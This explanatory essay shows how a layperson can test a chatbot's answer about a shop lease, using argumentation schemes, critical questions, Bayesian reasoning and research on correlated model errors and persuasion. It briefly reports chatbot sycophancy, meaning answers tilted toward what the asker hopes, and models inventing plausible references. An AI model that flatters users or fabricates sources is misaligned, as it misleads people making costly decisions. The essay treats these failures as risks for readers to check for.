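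Bias or carelessness would undercut the chatbot's answer without showing that the tenant has to stay. Carneades treats untrustworthiness as an exception, so a challenger has to support the charge. Evidence that the chatbot gave the tenant and the landlord contradictory answers is enough to do that, but a general worry about sycophancy is not.

### Consistency: does a second model's agreement help?

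Asking another chatbot is a weak way to check whether other experts agree, because language models learn from much the same text and their mistakes overlap. Agreement between two human experts is usually better evidence, since they trained separately and make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

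Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual correlation for people at 0.1 to 0.3.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors:

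both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims about leases. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Using one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise the figure to about 9.8%. Between models from different families, the correlation was 0.26, which would still give about 8.2%.

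They also had pairs drawn from 15 downloadable models judge whether statements were true. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made little or no difference to how often both accepted the same false statement.

Adding more models does not remove the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models a set of competition mathematics problems, and all 67 missed the same 5.2% of them. That was more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though this figure rests on only 17 problems. On graduate-level science questions that, like the shop owner's question, had no multiple-choice options, every model tested failed on 12.7%.

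Agreement between models is better evidence that a source exists than a single model's citation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that academic references produced independently by three or more models matched a real publication 95.6% of the time, nearly six times the rate for a single model. A real paper is in many models' training data, whereas models that invent a reference tend to invent different ones.

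The same probably holds for court decisions, though that study covered academic references. If the shop owner asks another chatbot for cases about leaking roofs without mentioning *Marsh v Delaney*, and it names that decision, the decision is probably real. But it may not help her. The three models that Curran and colleagues tested named the same law about 40% of the time, but pointed to the same passage in it only 8% of the time.

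She learns more if the second chatbot answers no, because then at least one of them is wrong, and the second one's reasons may include a clause that the first one missed. That clause would be a rebutter if it holds her to the full term. If the second chatbot agrees with the first, she knows little more than before. She should not paste the first answer into the second conversation, because the second model may simply agree with it.

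### Backup evidence: do the sources exist, and do they support the answer?

The chatbot has already cited a clause and a court decision as evidence. In Carneades, that answers the backup question for now, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is good.

Models still invent sources. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of accurate references ranged from 10.2% for the worst model to 98.4% for the best. A reference to a real paper may also get details wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced as many verifiable references as Claude Opus 4.6, but gave the correct authors less than half as often.

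An invented reference rarely looks odd. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabrications that paired a real journal or conference with a title it never published, or real surnames from the field with a paper none of those people wrote. An invented court decision can similarly have plausible parties, a real court and a plausible year.

AI answers more often cite a real statute that does not support the claim than a statute that does not exist. *Place Matters* found that only 0.5% of answers cited a law that did not exist, but more than half of the summaries contained an error. Few of the answers cited court decisions, so the 0.5% figure is weak evidence of how often AI invents cases. In the basic system that Liang and colleagues tested, the cited evidence fully supported only 70.2% of the important claims.

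Liang and colleagues separate three checks: whether someone can find the source, whether it applies to the situation, and whether it supports the claim. The shop owner can make the first check on *Marsh v Delaney* by searching AustLII, a free database of Australian law. If she finds the decision, its opening paragraphs will probably show whether it concerned a shop in her state. It is harder for a layperson to judge whether the decision supports her case, because the court may have let the other tenant leave for a reason unrelated to leaks.

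Fact-checkers work in a similar way. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and web addresses often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to find out what other sources said about the site, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time.

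The advice to leave the page comes from research on websites, but the reason for it applies at least as strongly to a chatbot. Whoever makes a website controls how trustworthy it looks, and a language model can produce a convincing answer whether or not it is true. Asking the chatbot whether *Marsh v Delaney* is a real case is like staying on the page, because the same system writes the reply. Rereading the three reasons to see whether they sound right has the same weakness.

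Her best source is the lease, which she already has. If clause 18 is about signage, the first reason fails, though some other clause might still let her leave. If the clause matches the quotation, she can rely on the document that binds her landlord instead of on the chatbot. She should also read the surrounding clauses, because one of them may require a particular form of notice or rule out leaving early. This is the only one of the six checks likely to give her a direct reason to think the answer is wrong. Confirming that the clause exists won't settle whether her leak is a "serious defect", which is a question about the reasons themselves.

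### Which question to ask first

The shop owner is unlikely to work through all six questions with equal care, so the table ranks them by how much she can expect to learn per minute. The ranking is a judgement and the times are guesses, because none of these studies timed laypeople carrying out the checks.

| Rank | Question | Her quickest check | Rough time | What a bad result does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
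| 1 | Backup evidence | Read clause 18 and the clauses around it, then search for the decision | 2 minutes for the clause, 10 for the decision | Removes a reason, or shows that the lease forbids leaving |
| 2 | Field | Ask which Act the answer relies on and look up whether it covers shops | 5 minutes | Cuts the link between the law cited and her shop |
| 3 | Opinion | Reread the hedges, then ask again in neutral words | 5 minutes | Leaves her without a clear answer to rely on |
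| 4 | Trustworthiness | Ask as the landlord | 5 minutes | Gives her evidence of bias |
| 5 | Consistency | Ask a different chatbot, without showing it the first answer | 5 minutes | Shows that at least one answer is wrong |
| 6 | Expertise | Look for test scores on shop leases in her state | 30 minutes, probably for nothing | Removes the premise that the chatbot is a good source |

The checks for opinion and trustworthiness overlap, so if she has time for only one, posing as the landlord when she asks covers most of both. The consistency check ranks low because the second chatbot will most likely agree with the first, and she would learn little from that.

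The question about expertise comes last only because she has a single lease and would have to do the research herself. A company planning to run hundreds of leases through the same chatbot should start with that question, by having a lawyer check its answers on a sample of leases. The order would also change if the answer cited nothing, because she would have no source to look up until she asked for one.

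## Questioning the reasons inside an explanation

After the shop owner finds clause 18 in her lease, she still has to decide whether a leaking stockroom roof is a "serious defect". Walton's questions for expert opinion don't help much with this, because they test the source. But each reason in an explanation is a small argument with a scheme of its own, and the scheme comes with its own critical questions. She can test a reason in four steps:

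1. Find the conclusion, the claim that the reason supports.
2. Find the premises, including any that the answer leaves unstated.
3. Name the pattern that leads from the premises to the conclusion.
4. Ask the critical questions for that pattern.

### Three arguments about the lease

The chatbot's first two reasons make a single argument from a rule. Clause 18 supplies the rule and the four months of leaking supply the facts, so neither is enough on its own to get her out of the lease. The rule covers serious defects, but writing the argument out shows that the chatbot never stated that the leak is one.

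The questions for this pattern are whether the rule covers the case, whether another rule overrides it, and whether the case is an exception. If the lease defines a serious defect as one that forces the shop to close, and she has stayed open, clause 18 doesn't cover her leak. If the 60 days run from a written report, and she only phoned, the landlord may not have missed a deadline. She knows how she reported the leak, but the chatbot has that information only if she provided it.

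The court decision is an argument from analogy. *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) uses a version of Walton's scheme for this kind of argument, in which one case is similar to another, something is true in the first, and so it is true in the second. She should ask whether the judge really let the other shopkeeper leave, whether the two cases differ in a way that matters, and whether a similar case went the other way. If the other shopkeeper's ceiling collapsed onto the sales floor, that case is a poor match for a drip in the stockroom. Even if the analogy fails, the argument from clause 18 still supports the conclusion separately.

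Suppose the chatbot adds that she should give notice this week, because every month she stays she pays more rent and more of her stock gets damp. This is an argument from consequences, which concludes that someone should or should not do something because of the good or harm that will result. The conclusion has changed from "she can leave" to "she should leave", and the benefits of leaving are no evidence that the lease allows it. She should ask how likely the consequences are, what evidence there is for them, and what reasons there are against giving notice. Moving costs money, and if her notice is invalid she could owe rent for the remaining two years. She therefore needs to settle first whether the argument from clause 18 holds.

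### An early trial on a GPT-3 article

In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, Martin Hinton and Jean Wagemans applied a similar but more elaborate procedure to the arguments in an opinion article that the Guardian published in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. The newspaper had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to persuade readers that they had nothing to fear from AI. GPT-3 produced eight versions, and editors combined parts of them into the published article.

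Hinton and Wagemans first looked for an argument in each paragraph, rewrote it in the form "conclusion, because premise" and named its type. They then tested it in three stages:

- **Process:** Is the argument relevant to the issue, and does its conclusion add anything to its premise?
- **Reasoning:** Is the premise acceptable, and does the "lever", the link from premise to conclusion, hold?
- **Language:** Is the wording clear, consistent and complete enough for the argument to work?

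Nine of the article's seventeen paragraphs appeared to contain an argument. Hinton and Wagemans left out two that argued against the article's main claim and two that repeated earlier points, then analysed the other five in full:

| Argument, as rewritten | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans need not worry, because they have nothing to fear | Criterion | Rejected: the premise repeats the conclusion |
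| AI needs attention, because any other living thing does | Similarity | Rejected: AI has no emotional needs, so the likeness fails |
| GPT-3 is a servant of humans, because it only does what humans program it to do | Definition | Accepted |
| The article contributes to the debate about AI, because an American reader said so | Authority | Rejected: an unnamed reader has no authority on the matter |
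| Robots need rights, because we have rights | Equality | Rejected: off the topic, and unclear about who "we" are |

Even the accepted argument gave little support to GPT-3's case, because a servant of some humans can still harm other humans. Rewording the last argument without "we" made it acceptable, but it was still irrelevant to the topic.

The verdicts depend on how the analyst rewrites the text. The American reader had called GPT-3's writing "certainly entertaining" but had not said that it contributed to a debate. Applying Walton's opinion question would therefore have ruled out the fourth argument before anyone considered the reader's authority.

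Hinton and Wagemans did not apply the same tests to any human columns, so the result of one acceptable argument in five can't show that GPT-3 argued worse than a columnist. They also judged each argument separately and did not assess whether GPT-3's article was coherent as a whole.

### Model-written arguments since GPT-3

Later models write far more convincing arguments. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers compared model-written arguments with human comments that had changed somebody's opinion, and in 83% of cases they thought the model's argument was more likely to change that person's view. An argument's flaws can also become harder to see as it becomes more persuasive. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that models could rewrite arguments in emotional terms with near-human coherence, and that this framing made people worse at detecting fallacies.

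Models also tend to use arguments that look rigorous. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found appeals to logic in 68.9% of models' everyday conversations, compared with 22.6% of human responses. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with heavy use of a model relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than essays people wrote themselves. The expert-opinion questions are therefore also useful for testing any expert the model cites within an explanation.

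The evidence on the quality of reasoning is less favorable to models, though much of it concerns older or smaller ones. In *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025), student debaters selected arguments with better logical reasoning than GPT-4o did, but the two performed similarly in appeals to credibility and emotion. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated counterarguments by four open models on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model scored about 3.5 for countering the original argument, but only 2.7 for relevance. Relevance was also one of GPT-3's weaknesses.

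*Argument Collapse* (2026) found that in debate essays, human writers continued a rebuttal into the next paragraph 21.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for models. A single paragraph of rebuttal can be enough, but a reader should check whether the model has answered the objection or only mentioned it.

### Naming the pattern

Systems that automate critical questions, such as *TRACE*, must identify the argument's scheme correctly, because the scheme determines which questions to ask. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses schemes in the same way to test models' moral reasoning.

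Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tested how well seven language models could name the schemes used in 686 arguments from Kialo, a debating website. The test covered seven common schemes, including expert opinion, analogy and consequences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 65% accuracy when given descriptions of the schemes and two examples of each. Asking models to reason step by step usually made no difference or made them worse.

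Models did much better on arguments that other models had written to fit a scheme. On four of the schemes, the best accuracy was 72% for the human arguments and 100% for the generated ones. The generated arguments often revealed the answer through labelled premises and phrases such as "is an expert in". A chatbot's answer about a lease has no such labels, so it is probably closer to the human arguments in difficulty.

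The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But people also disagree about which scheme an argument fits. The researchers class the Kialo argument "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" (the World Health Organization) as expert opinion, but it also resembles an argument from consequences, since it implies that people should wear masks because they reduce transmission.

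A reader can use both patterns, the first to ask about the WHO's evidence and the second to ask about the drawbacks of masks. If no pattern seems to fit, the reader can ask Hinton and Wagemans's two general questions, whether the premise is acceptable and whether it supports the conclusion.

Identifying an argument's pattern also doesn't show whether the argument is good. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, treat an argument as fallacious only if it fails one of its scheme's critical questions. They compare two appeals to experts. One cites a professor of virology to argue that sneezing can spread viruses, and the other cites Stephen Hawking to argue that AI could end the human race. Both arguments have the same form, but they count only the second as a fallacy, presumably because Hawking was a physicist, not an AI expert.

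Software that looks for fallacies often fails to separate the two steps. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, trained a classifier on news comments that people had labelled as fallacious or not. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the sound comments in the original data. It wrongly flagged 58.9% of sound arguments that a model had written using the same schemes as the fallacies, such as a climate argument citing a real climatologist.

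Human annotators checked a sample of the new arguments and judged nearly all of them sound. To test whether the new arguments were just harder to classify, the researchers had the model write equally careful arguments on the same topics using different schemes. The classifier usually labelled these with the fallacy that corresponds to their scheme, so it had learned to recognise schemes and was treating them as faults.

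Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model, showed a weaker version of the effect, flagging 24.1% of the original sound comments and 37.6% of the new arguments. When the researchers asked only whether each argument was fallacious, and not which type of fallacy it was, the difference reversed. The models in this test also answered without reasoning first, which may have made them worse at identifying fallacies. Still, a reader who asks a chatbot to list the fallacies in an explanation should treat a label such as "appeal to authority" as a reason to ask the scheme's questions rather than as a verdict.

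### Goldman's novice and the better debater

Even with the right questions, a layperson may be unable to judge the answers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert too. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

- **The experts' arguments:** These include the case each makes for their own view and against the other's.
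- **Agreement from other experts:** Another expert's agreement adds support only if they would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted followers add nothing.
- **Appraisals by other experts:** These include formal credentials.
- **Interests and biases:** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for those sponsored by non-profit organisations.
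- **Track records:** Goldman prefers these, but admits that a novice can seldom find them.

The last four are about the source, and Walton's questions already cover most of them. Only the first uses the reasons. Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into "esoteric" ones, whose truth the novice cannot judge, and "exoteric" ones, which the novice can check. Usually, most of the important premises are esoteric, and the novice also cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

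Goldman suggests an indirect way around this. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other rebuts nothing. A novice who can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct can still see that the first expert is doing better. The best explanation for this may be that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that even a run of convincing rebuttals shows only familiarity with the subject and skill in arguing. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outperform experts in debate unless the experts are also skilled debaters. As an example, Levy cites disputes about climate change, where both sides appear to offer good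 replies.

Language models weaken the inference further. A person has to study an unfamiliar field to answer objections well, so good answers are at least some evidence of that study. A chatbot can reply fluently to almost any objection within seconds, even when its original answer was wrong. The shop owner also hears only one side, so there is no debate from which to infer who knows more.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) offers some evidence that a model's style is a poor guide to the grounds for its claims. The study compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' essays used more rhetorical devices relative to markers of evidence and real uncertainty. They also contained twice as many hesitant phrases that did not specify what was uncertain. Some of that hesitancy may come from the models' instructions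 to engage honestly with uncertainty. The study counted features of style and did not check whether the claims were true.

### What a reader can still check

Levy's criticism applies to judging the expert by the performance, but it has less force against checking what the expert said, provided the reader sticks to exoteric statements. GPT-3's article contained the claim that "robot" comes from a Greek word for "slave". Anyone can look the word up in a dictionary and find that it comes from Czech, without knowing how GPT-3 works or how well it usually argues. If the shop owner's chatbot gives the notice period as three months in one paragraph and 60 days in another, she needs no legal training to see that something is wrong.

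These checks are better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. A consistent explanation with true premises may leave out something that defeats it, such as a law that overrides the clause. The experiment with false headlines also showed that a valid argument from invented facts can still mislead. Even an apparent contradiction may turn out to be a general rule and an exception to it.

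For each premise in an explanation, a reader can decide whether to question the premise itself or its source by asking, "If this were false, could I find out?" If so, checking the premise is better than trusting the source, however reliable the source is. If not, the reader is taking the premise on the source's word, and Walton's expert-opinion questions apply to it. Those questions also apply to an answer given without reasons, and to the step from the premises to the conclusion when judging that step takes training.

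The shop owner can read clause 18 herself, and she knows better than the chatbot when the leak began and how she reported it. Unless the lease defines "serious defect", she probably can't judge whether a court would apply the term to her roof. She is relying on the chatbot's legal competence for that judgement, and with two years' rent at stake, she should check it with a solicitor.

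## How much belief an answered question should add or remove

Suppose the shop owner asks about her lease again, this time posing as the landlord, and gets the opposite answer. She should be less sure that she can leave. But Walton doesn't say how much each of his critical questions should count, so she can't work out how much less sure to be, or whether a second chatbot agreeing that she can leave should restore her confidence.

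Some researchers, including Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Jos Hornikx, use probability theory to set the weights. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) compares two arguments with the same structure. One is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The other is that a drug is safe because the *Lancet*, a medical journal, has reported 50 studies that found no side effects. The second is much stronger because 50 studies would probably have found any side effects, whereas it would be hard to prove that there are no ghosts even if there were none.

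### Bayes' rule for a source's word

Let A be the claim that she can leave. Let t be the probability that the source says A if A is true, and f the probability that it says A if A is false. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of A after hearing the source = odds of A before × t / f

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 0.75. The fraction t/f is called the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the source is equally likely to say A whether or not A is true, so hearing it say A should not change how much you believe A.

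Suppose she starts with no idea whether she can leave, which means even odds. The rates below are illustrative:

| What she hears | Odds afterwards | Belief that she can leave |
|---|---|---|
| One source says yes, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 0.75 |
| One source says yes, but tends to say what the asker hopes, so f = 0.7 | 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 | 0.56 |
| Two independent sources say yes, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.90 |
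| Two sources that share errors say yes | 3 × 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 3.56 | 0.78 |

In the last row, 0.95 and 0.80 are the rates at which the second source answers yes when the first has already answered yes. Because language models make some of the same mistakes, this row describes two chatbots better than the row above.

The second chatbot's agreement adds only 3 points to her belief, but its disagreement would remove 32. Once the first has said yes, the second says no with probability 0.05 if she can leave and 0.20 if she can't. A no would therefore lower her odds from 3 to 3 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.75, a belief of 0.43. The chance of a no is only about 9%, so she will usually learn little from the second chatbot.

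The same method applies to the landlord test. Suppose the chatbot favours landlords as much as it favours tenants. It then wrongly says no to 70% of landlords whose tenants can leave, and rightly says no to 90% of those whose tenants can't. The ratio for its second answer is 0.7 / 0.9, which cancels the 0.9 / 0.7 from its first, so her belief returns to its starting value of 0.5.

### What each question changes

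The answers to Walton's questions about expertise and field affect both rates. A competent source has a high t and a low f, and the two are closer together when it speaks outside its field. Trustworthiness mostly affects f, because a flatterer says yes even when the answer is no. The opinion question is whether the source actually said A. If it only said that she "may" be able to leave, she needs the ratio for that weaker statement.

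The consistency question brings in further sources, each with its own ratio, which depends on what the earlier sources said. Backup evidence also has its own ratio if she can examine it. But once she has read clause 18, she shouldn't count the chatbot's report of it as separate support.

The six questions don't cover the starting odds. If only one lease in ten lets a tenant leave in circumstances like hers, she should start at odds of 1 to 9. A source with a likelihood ratio of 3 then raises her belief that she can leave from 0.10 to 0.25, so she probably still can't.

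An undercutter moves the ratio towards 1, so it can at most return her to her starting belief. Only a rebutter, which is evidence with a ratio below 1, can take her lower than that.

How much an answer changes her belief also depends on what answer she expected. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to flatter (f = 0.7) or not (f = 0.3). After it says yes, her belief is 0.64. If a published test then shows that it doesn't flatter, her belief rises by 11 points to 0.75. If the test shows that it does, her belief falls by 8 points to 0.56. Had she been 90% sure beforehand that it didn't flatter, a test confirming this would have raised her belief by only 2 points, while a test showing that it did flatter would have lowered it by 16.

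### How far strong reasons can go

Hahn and colleagues show that a source of doubtful reliability can change belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. In one of their examples, the source has a 60% chance of being reliable. Assume that a reliable source always reports correctly and that an unreliable one reports the evidence half the time regardless of the truth. For evidence that would settle the matter if it were real:

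- t = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- f = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

From even odds, belief reaches 0.8 and can go no higher on this source's word.

The limit depends on how easily an unreliable source could produce equally strong reasons. If it could do this only 5% of the time, t would be 0.62, f would be 0.02 and belief would reach 0.97. Language models also produce fluent arguments for wrong answers, so the lower limit is more realistic for a chatbot. The shop owner can get past that limit only by checking the reasons herself or finding another source.

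### How people weigh sources

People's judgements follow this pattern at least roughly. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another. In one, Dave says a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty experiments found no side effects. He read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced his listener should be.

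Both the number of experiments and the source significantly affected ratings, which were especially high when fifty experiments came with a reliable source. This fits a rule that multiplies the strength of the message by the reliability of the source. But the experiment tested only the direction of the effects, not whether the students gave each factor the right weight. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris and colleagues, 2016) later reported quantitative support for a Bayesian model.

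Other experiments suggest that people sometimes adjust their beliefs too much. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people to rate their belief in claims from 0 to 10, such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, before and after learning who had made them. Reliable sources, such as a nurse, raised belief by about 1.8 points. Unreliable ones, such as a drug addict, lowered it by about 0.7, and by 1.7 in a repeat with 79 new participants.

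Lowering belief in a claim makes sense if its source is wrong more often than right, but a claim from an ignorant source should leave belief unchanged. Participants may have treated an undercutter (a reason to doubt that the argument supports the claim) as a rebutter (a reason to think the claim is false). Alternatively, they may have assumed at first that somebody competent had made the claim, and dropped that assumption when they learned that the source was a drug addict.

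Collins and colleagues also found that people use a claim to judge its source. Among 131 other participants, an unexpected claim lowered the source's rated reliability by about 1.1 points, and an expected one raised it by about 0.5. The replication confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the fall. This inference is reasonable, since someone who says the Earth is flat probably is unreliable. But it depends on the accuracy of the listener's own beliefs, so a reader who knows little about leases may trust a chatbot less when it correctly says something surprising.

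People can also give weight to things that have little to do with accuracy. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, a study of people eligible for jury service, better evidence raised an expert's persuasiveness ratings by 22 to 25 points. Being likeable raised them by 12 to 15 points, although none of Walton's questions is about likeability. By contrast, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* found that relevant expertise had a fairly small effect. When someone disagreed with a scientist's claim, average belief in the claim was 6.37 if the dissenter worked in the relevant field and 6.83 if not. The dissenter's conflict of interest made no significant difference overall.

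### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

All this assumes that an expert's word has a ratio well above 1. Moti Mizrahi denied this in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (2013). Mizrahi argues that such arguments are weak unless an expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true, and that research on expertise shows it doesn't. Mizrahi concludes from studies such as Philip Tetlock's 2005 work on political forecasts that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance and much less accurate than decision procedures, such as fixed formulas.

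Seidel (2014), in *From Reasonably Scrutinizing Authorities To Scepticism*, denies that the research shows this. Critics have also asked whether the argument undermines itself, since Mizrahi seems to trust experts about expertise. Mizrahi holds that scientific results rest on experiments and observations, not on anybody's say-so, which is a fair answer.

Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, accepts part of the evidence but argues that the studies show only that experts' predictions are unreliable, which is no reason to distrust expert opinion in general. This matters for the shop owner because she is asking what her lease allows today, not for a prediction such as who will win an election in five years.

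Walton objected that Mizrahi had considered only the claim that an expert said so, without the premises that answers to the critical questions would add. Mizrahi replied, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that nearly every version of the scheme, including Walton's, assumes that an expert's judgement is evidence. Mizrahi disputes this assumption, so adding premises about the expert's honesty or field doesn't by itself defend it.

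In *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, Botting (2018) objects to the other premise. If an expert says only that something is probably true, the listener should believe it just as tentatively. Botting considers an argument strong if it justifies this tentative belief, even if it would not justify firm belief. Botting adds that experts who perform no better than non-experts may still perform better than chance.

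Mizrahi's reply, *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, separates how well premises support a conclusion from how firmly anyone believes it. "Weak" describes the support, so Botting's point about tentative belief does not address Mizrahi's claim. On the comparison with chance, Mizrahi argues that novices know nothing about the subject and must be guessing, which makes them right half the time. This argument is much less convincing, because guessing gives 50% only when there are two equally likely options, and people without special training often know something. If novices and experts both scored 80% on a yes-or-no test, the experts' word would still be good evidence, even though it was no better than the novices'.

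Makuła (2022) argues in *The Devil is in the Framework* that Mizrahi's conclusion is correct but trivial. Mizrahi counts an argument as one from expert opinion only if a single expert's word is the only support for the claim. If the arguer adds the expert's evidence or the agreement of other experts, Mizrahi gives the argument a different name. This definition excludes the stronger cases, so the conclusion is only that weak arguments from expert opinion are weak.

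Makuła's diagnosis explains much of the dispute, but it leaves open the factual question of how much an expert's bare opinion is worth. Bayes' rule separates two questions that Mizrahi conflates. Mizrahi sometimes asks whether the expert's word makes the claim significantly more likely, and sometimes whether it makes the claim more likely true than false. The source that raised belief from 0.10 to 0.25 passes the first test but fails the second. No single answer will cover all experts, because the likelihood ratio may be close to 1 for a political forecaster but is very high for a pharmacist reading a dosage table.

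### When a source's accuracy can be measured

Botting also describes a better argument, in which the listener has evidence that the expert is usually right. In Mizrahi's version, the premises are that most of what E asserts on subject S is correct and that E asserts p about S, and the conclusion is that p is correct. Mizrahi accepts that the argument would be strong if the first premise were true, but thinks the research makes that premise doubtful for any given expert.

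With an AI system, people can test the premise directly. Suppose a lawyer writes 200 questions about shop leases, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. The chatbot answers yes to 90 of the 100 questions where yes is correct and to 30 of the 100 where no is correct. This gives the table's rates of 0.9 and 0.3, now measured instead of assumed. These rates are still estimates. With 100 questions, the true value of f could plausibly be from about 0.22 to 0.40, which would put belief between 0.80 and 0.69.

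An overall accuracy score is not enough to calculate the ratio. If the right answer to 80% of tenants' questions is yes, a chatbot that always says yes will be 80% accurate. But its ratio is 1, so its answer should not make a tenant any more or less confident that the right answer is yes.

Measured rates make some critical questions unnecessary. The shop owner no longer has to guess how competent the chatbot is, and f already includes the effect of any flattery, provided the lawyer worded the questions as hopeful tenants would. She still has to ask whether her lease resembles the ones in the test, whether she has understood the answer, and whether she has evidence that the chatbot didn't consider. A new version of the chatbot would need a new test.

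### The cost of doubting a better source

Suppose testing shows that the chatbot correctly answers 95% of yes-or-no questions, far more than the shop owner could alone. She questions every answer and takes the opposite view whenever a doubt remains. She therefore rejects half of the wrong answers and only a tenth of the right ones, so her discrimination is a respectable 40 points. But her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88, lower than the 0.95 she would have achieved by accepting every answer without question.

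The same skill at questioning has very different effects depending on how good the AI is:

| AI's accuracy = reader's accuracy if she follows every answer | Her accuracy if she rejects 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | How many times likelier she must be to reject a wrong answer than a right one to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 78% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 86% | 9 |
| 95% | 88% | 19 |
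| 99% | 89.6% | 99 |

She is five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, so her rejections help only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. Above that rate, wrong answers are so rare that she rejects more right answers than wrong ones. The track-record argument for preemption relies on the same arithmetic.

Readers may rely too much on their own judgment. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports five studies of how people respond to the opinions of economists and of the general public. People failed to give the economists' opinions more weight than the public's, partly because they overestimated their own knowledge. When the researchers undermined that confidence, people's beliefs moved more towards the experts'. A very accurate AI will also say more things that surprise a poorly informed reader, and Collins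 and colleagues' first experiment suggests that surprise lowers trust.

Asking critical questions is useful, but it is a mistake to take the opposite view from the chatbot's just because a doubt remains. Before she asks any questions, the odds that an answer is wrong are 5 to 95. A doubt that is five times as common with wrong answers as with right ones raises those odds to 25 to 95, so the answer is still about 79% likely to be right. If no doubt remains, the answer is about 97% likely to be right. On average, she will have doubts about 12 out of 100 answers. If she took those 12 to a solicitor who was always right and followed the chatbot on the rest, her accuracy would rise from 95% to 97.5%.

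Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but her two possible mistakes would cost her different amounts. Suppose leaving when the lease forbids it would cost her $100,000, and staying when she could have left would cost $20,000. She should then leave only if the chatbot's yes is more than about 83% likely to be right. At 95% she should leave, but if her questions have lowered the probability to 79%, she should stay, or pay for an hour of the solicitor's time before she gives notice.

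## Whether questions and opposing arguments help people judge AI answers

The shop owner's calculation used an invented figure, that with her questions she would be five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In two experiments that allow a comparison, one about meals and one about law-school questions, the ratio was below two.

### Critical questions without AI

People apply some critical questions without being taught them. In a 2017 interview study, Peter Jan Schellens and colleagues asked laypeople why they found some arguments stronger than others. Participants used general standards, such as relevance, and standards specific to a particular argument scheme, such as whether a cited authority had the right expertise.

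Teaching critical questions seems to improve people's own arguments. In 2011 Michael Nussbaum and Ordene Edwards reported that middle-school pupils who used them got better at weighing both sides of an issue. In 2013 Yi Song and Ralph Ferretti reported that college students who learned to ask and answer critical questions while revising their essays included more counterarguments and rebuttals than students who had learned only the argumentation schemes. But these students were improving their own essays, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer has to find the weak point in a persuasive argument that they didn't write.

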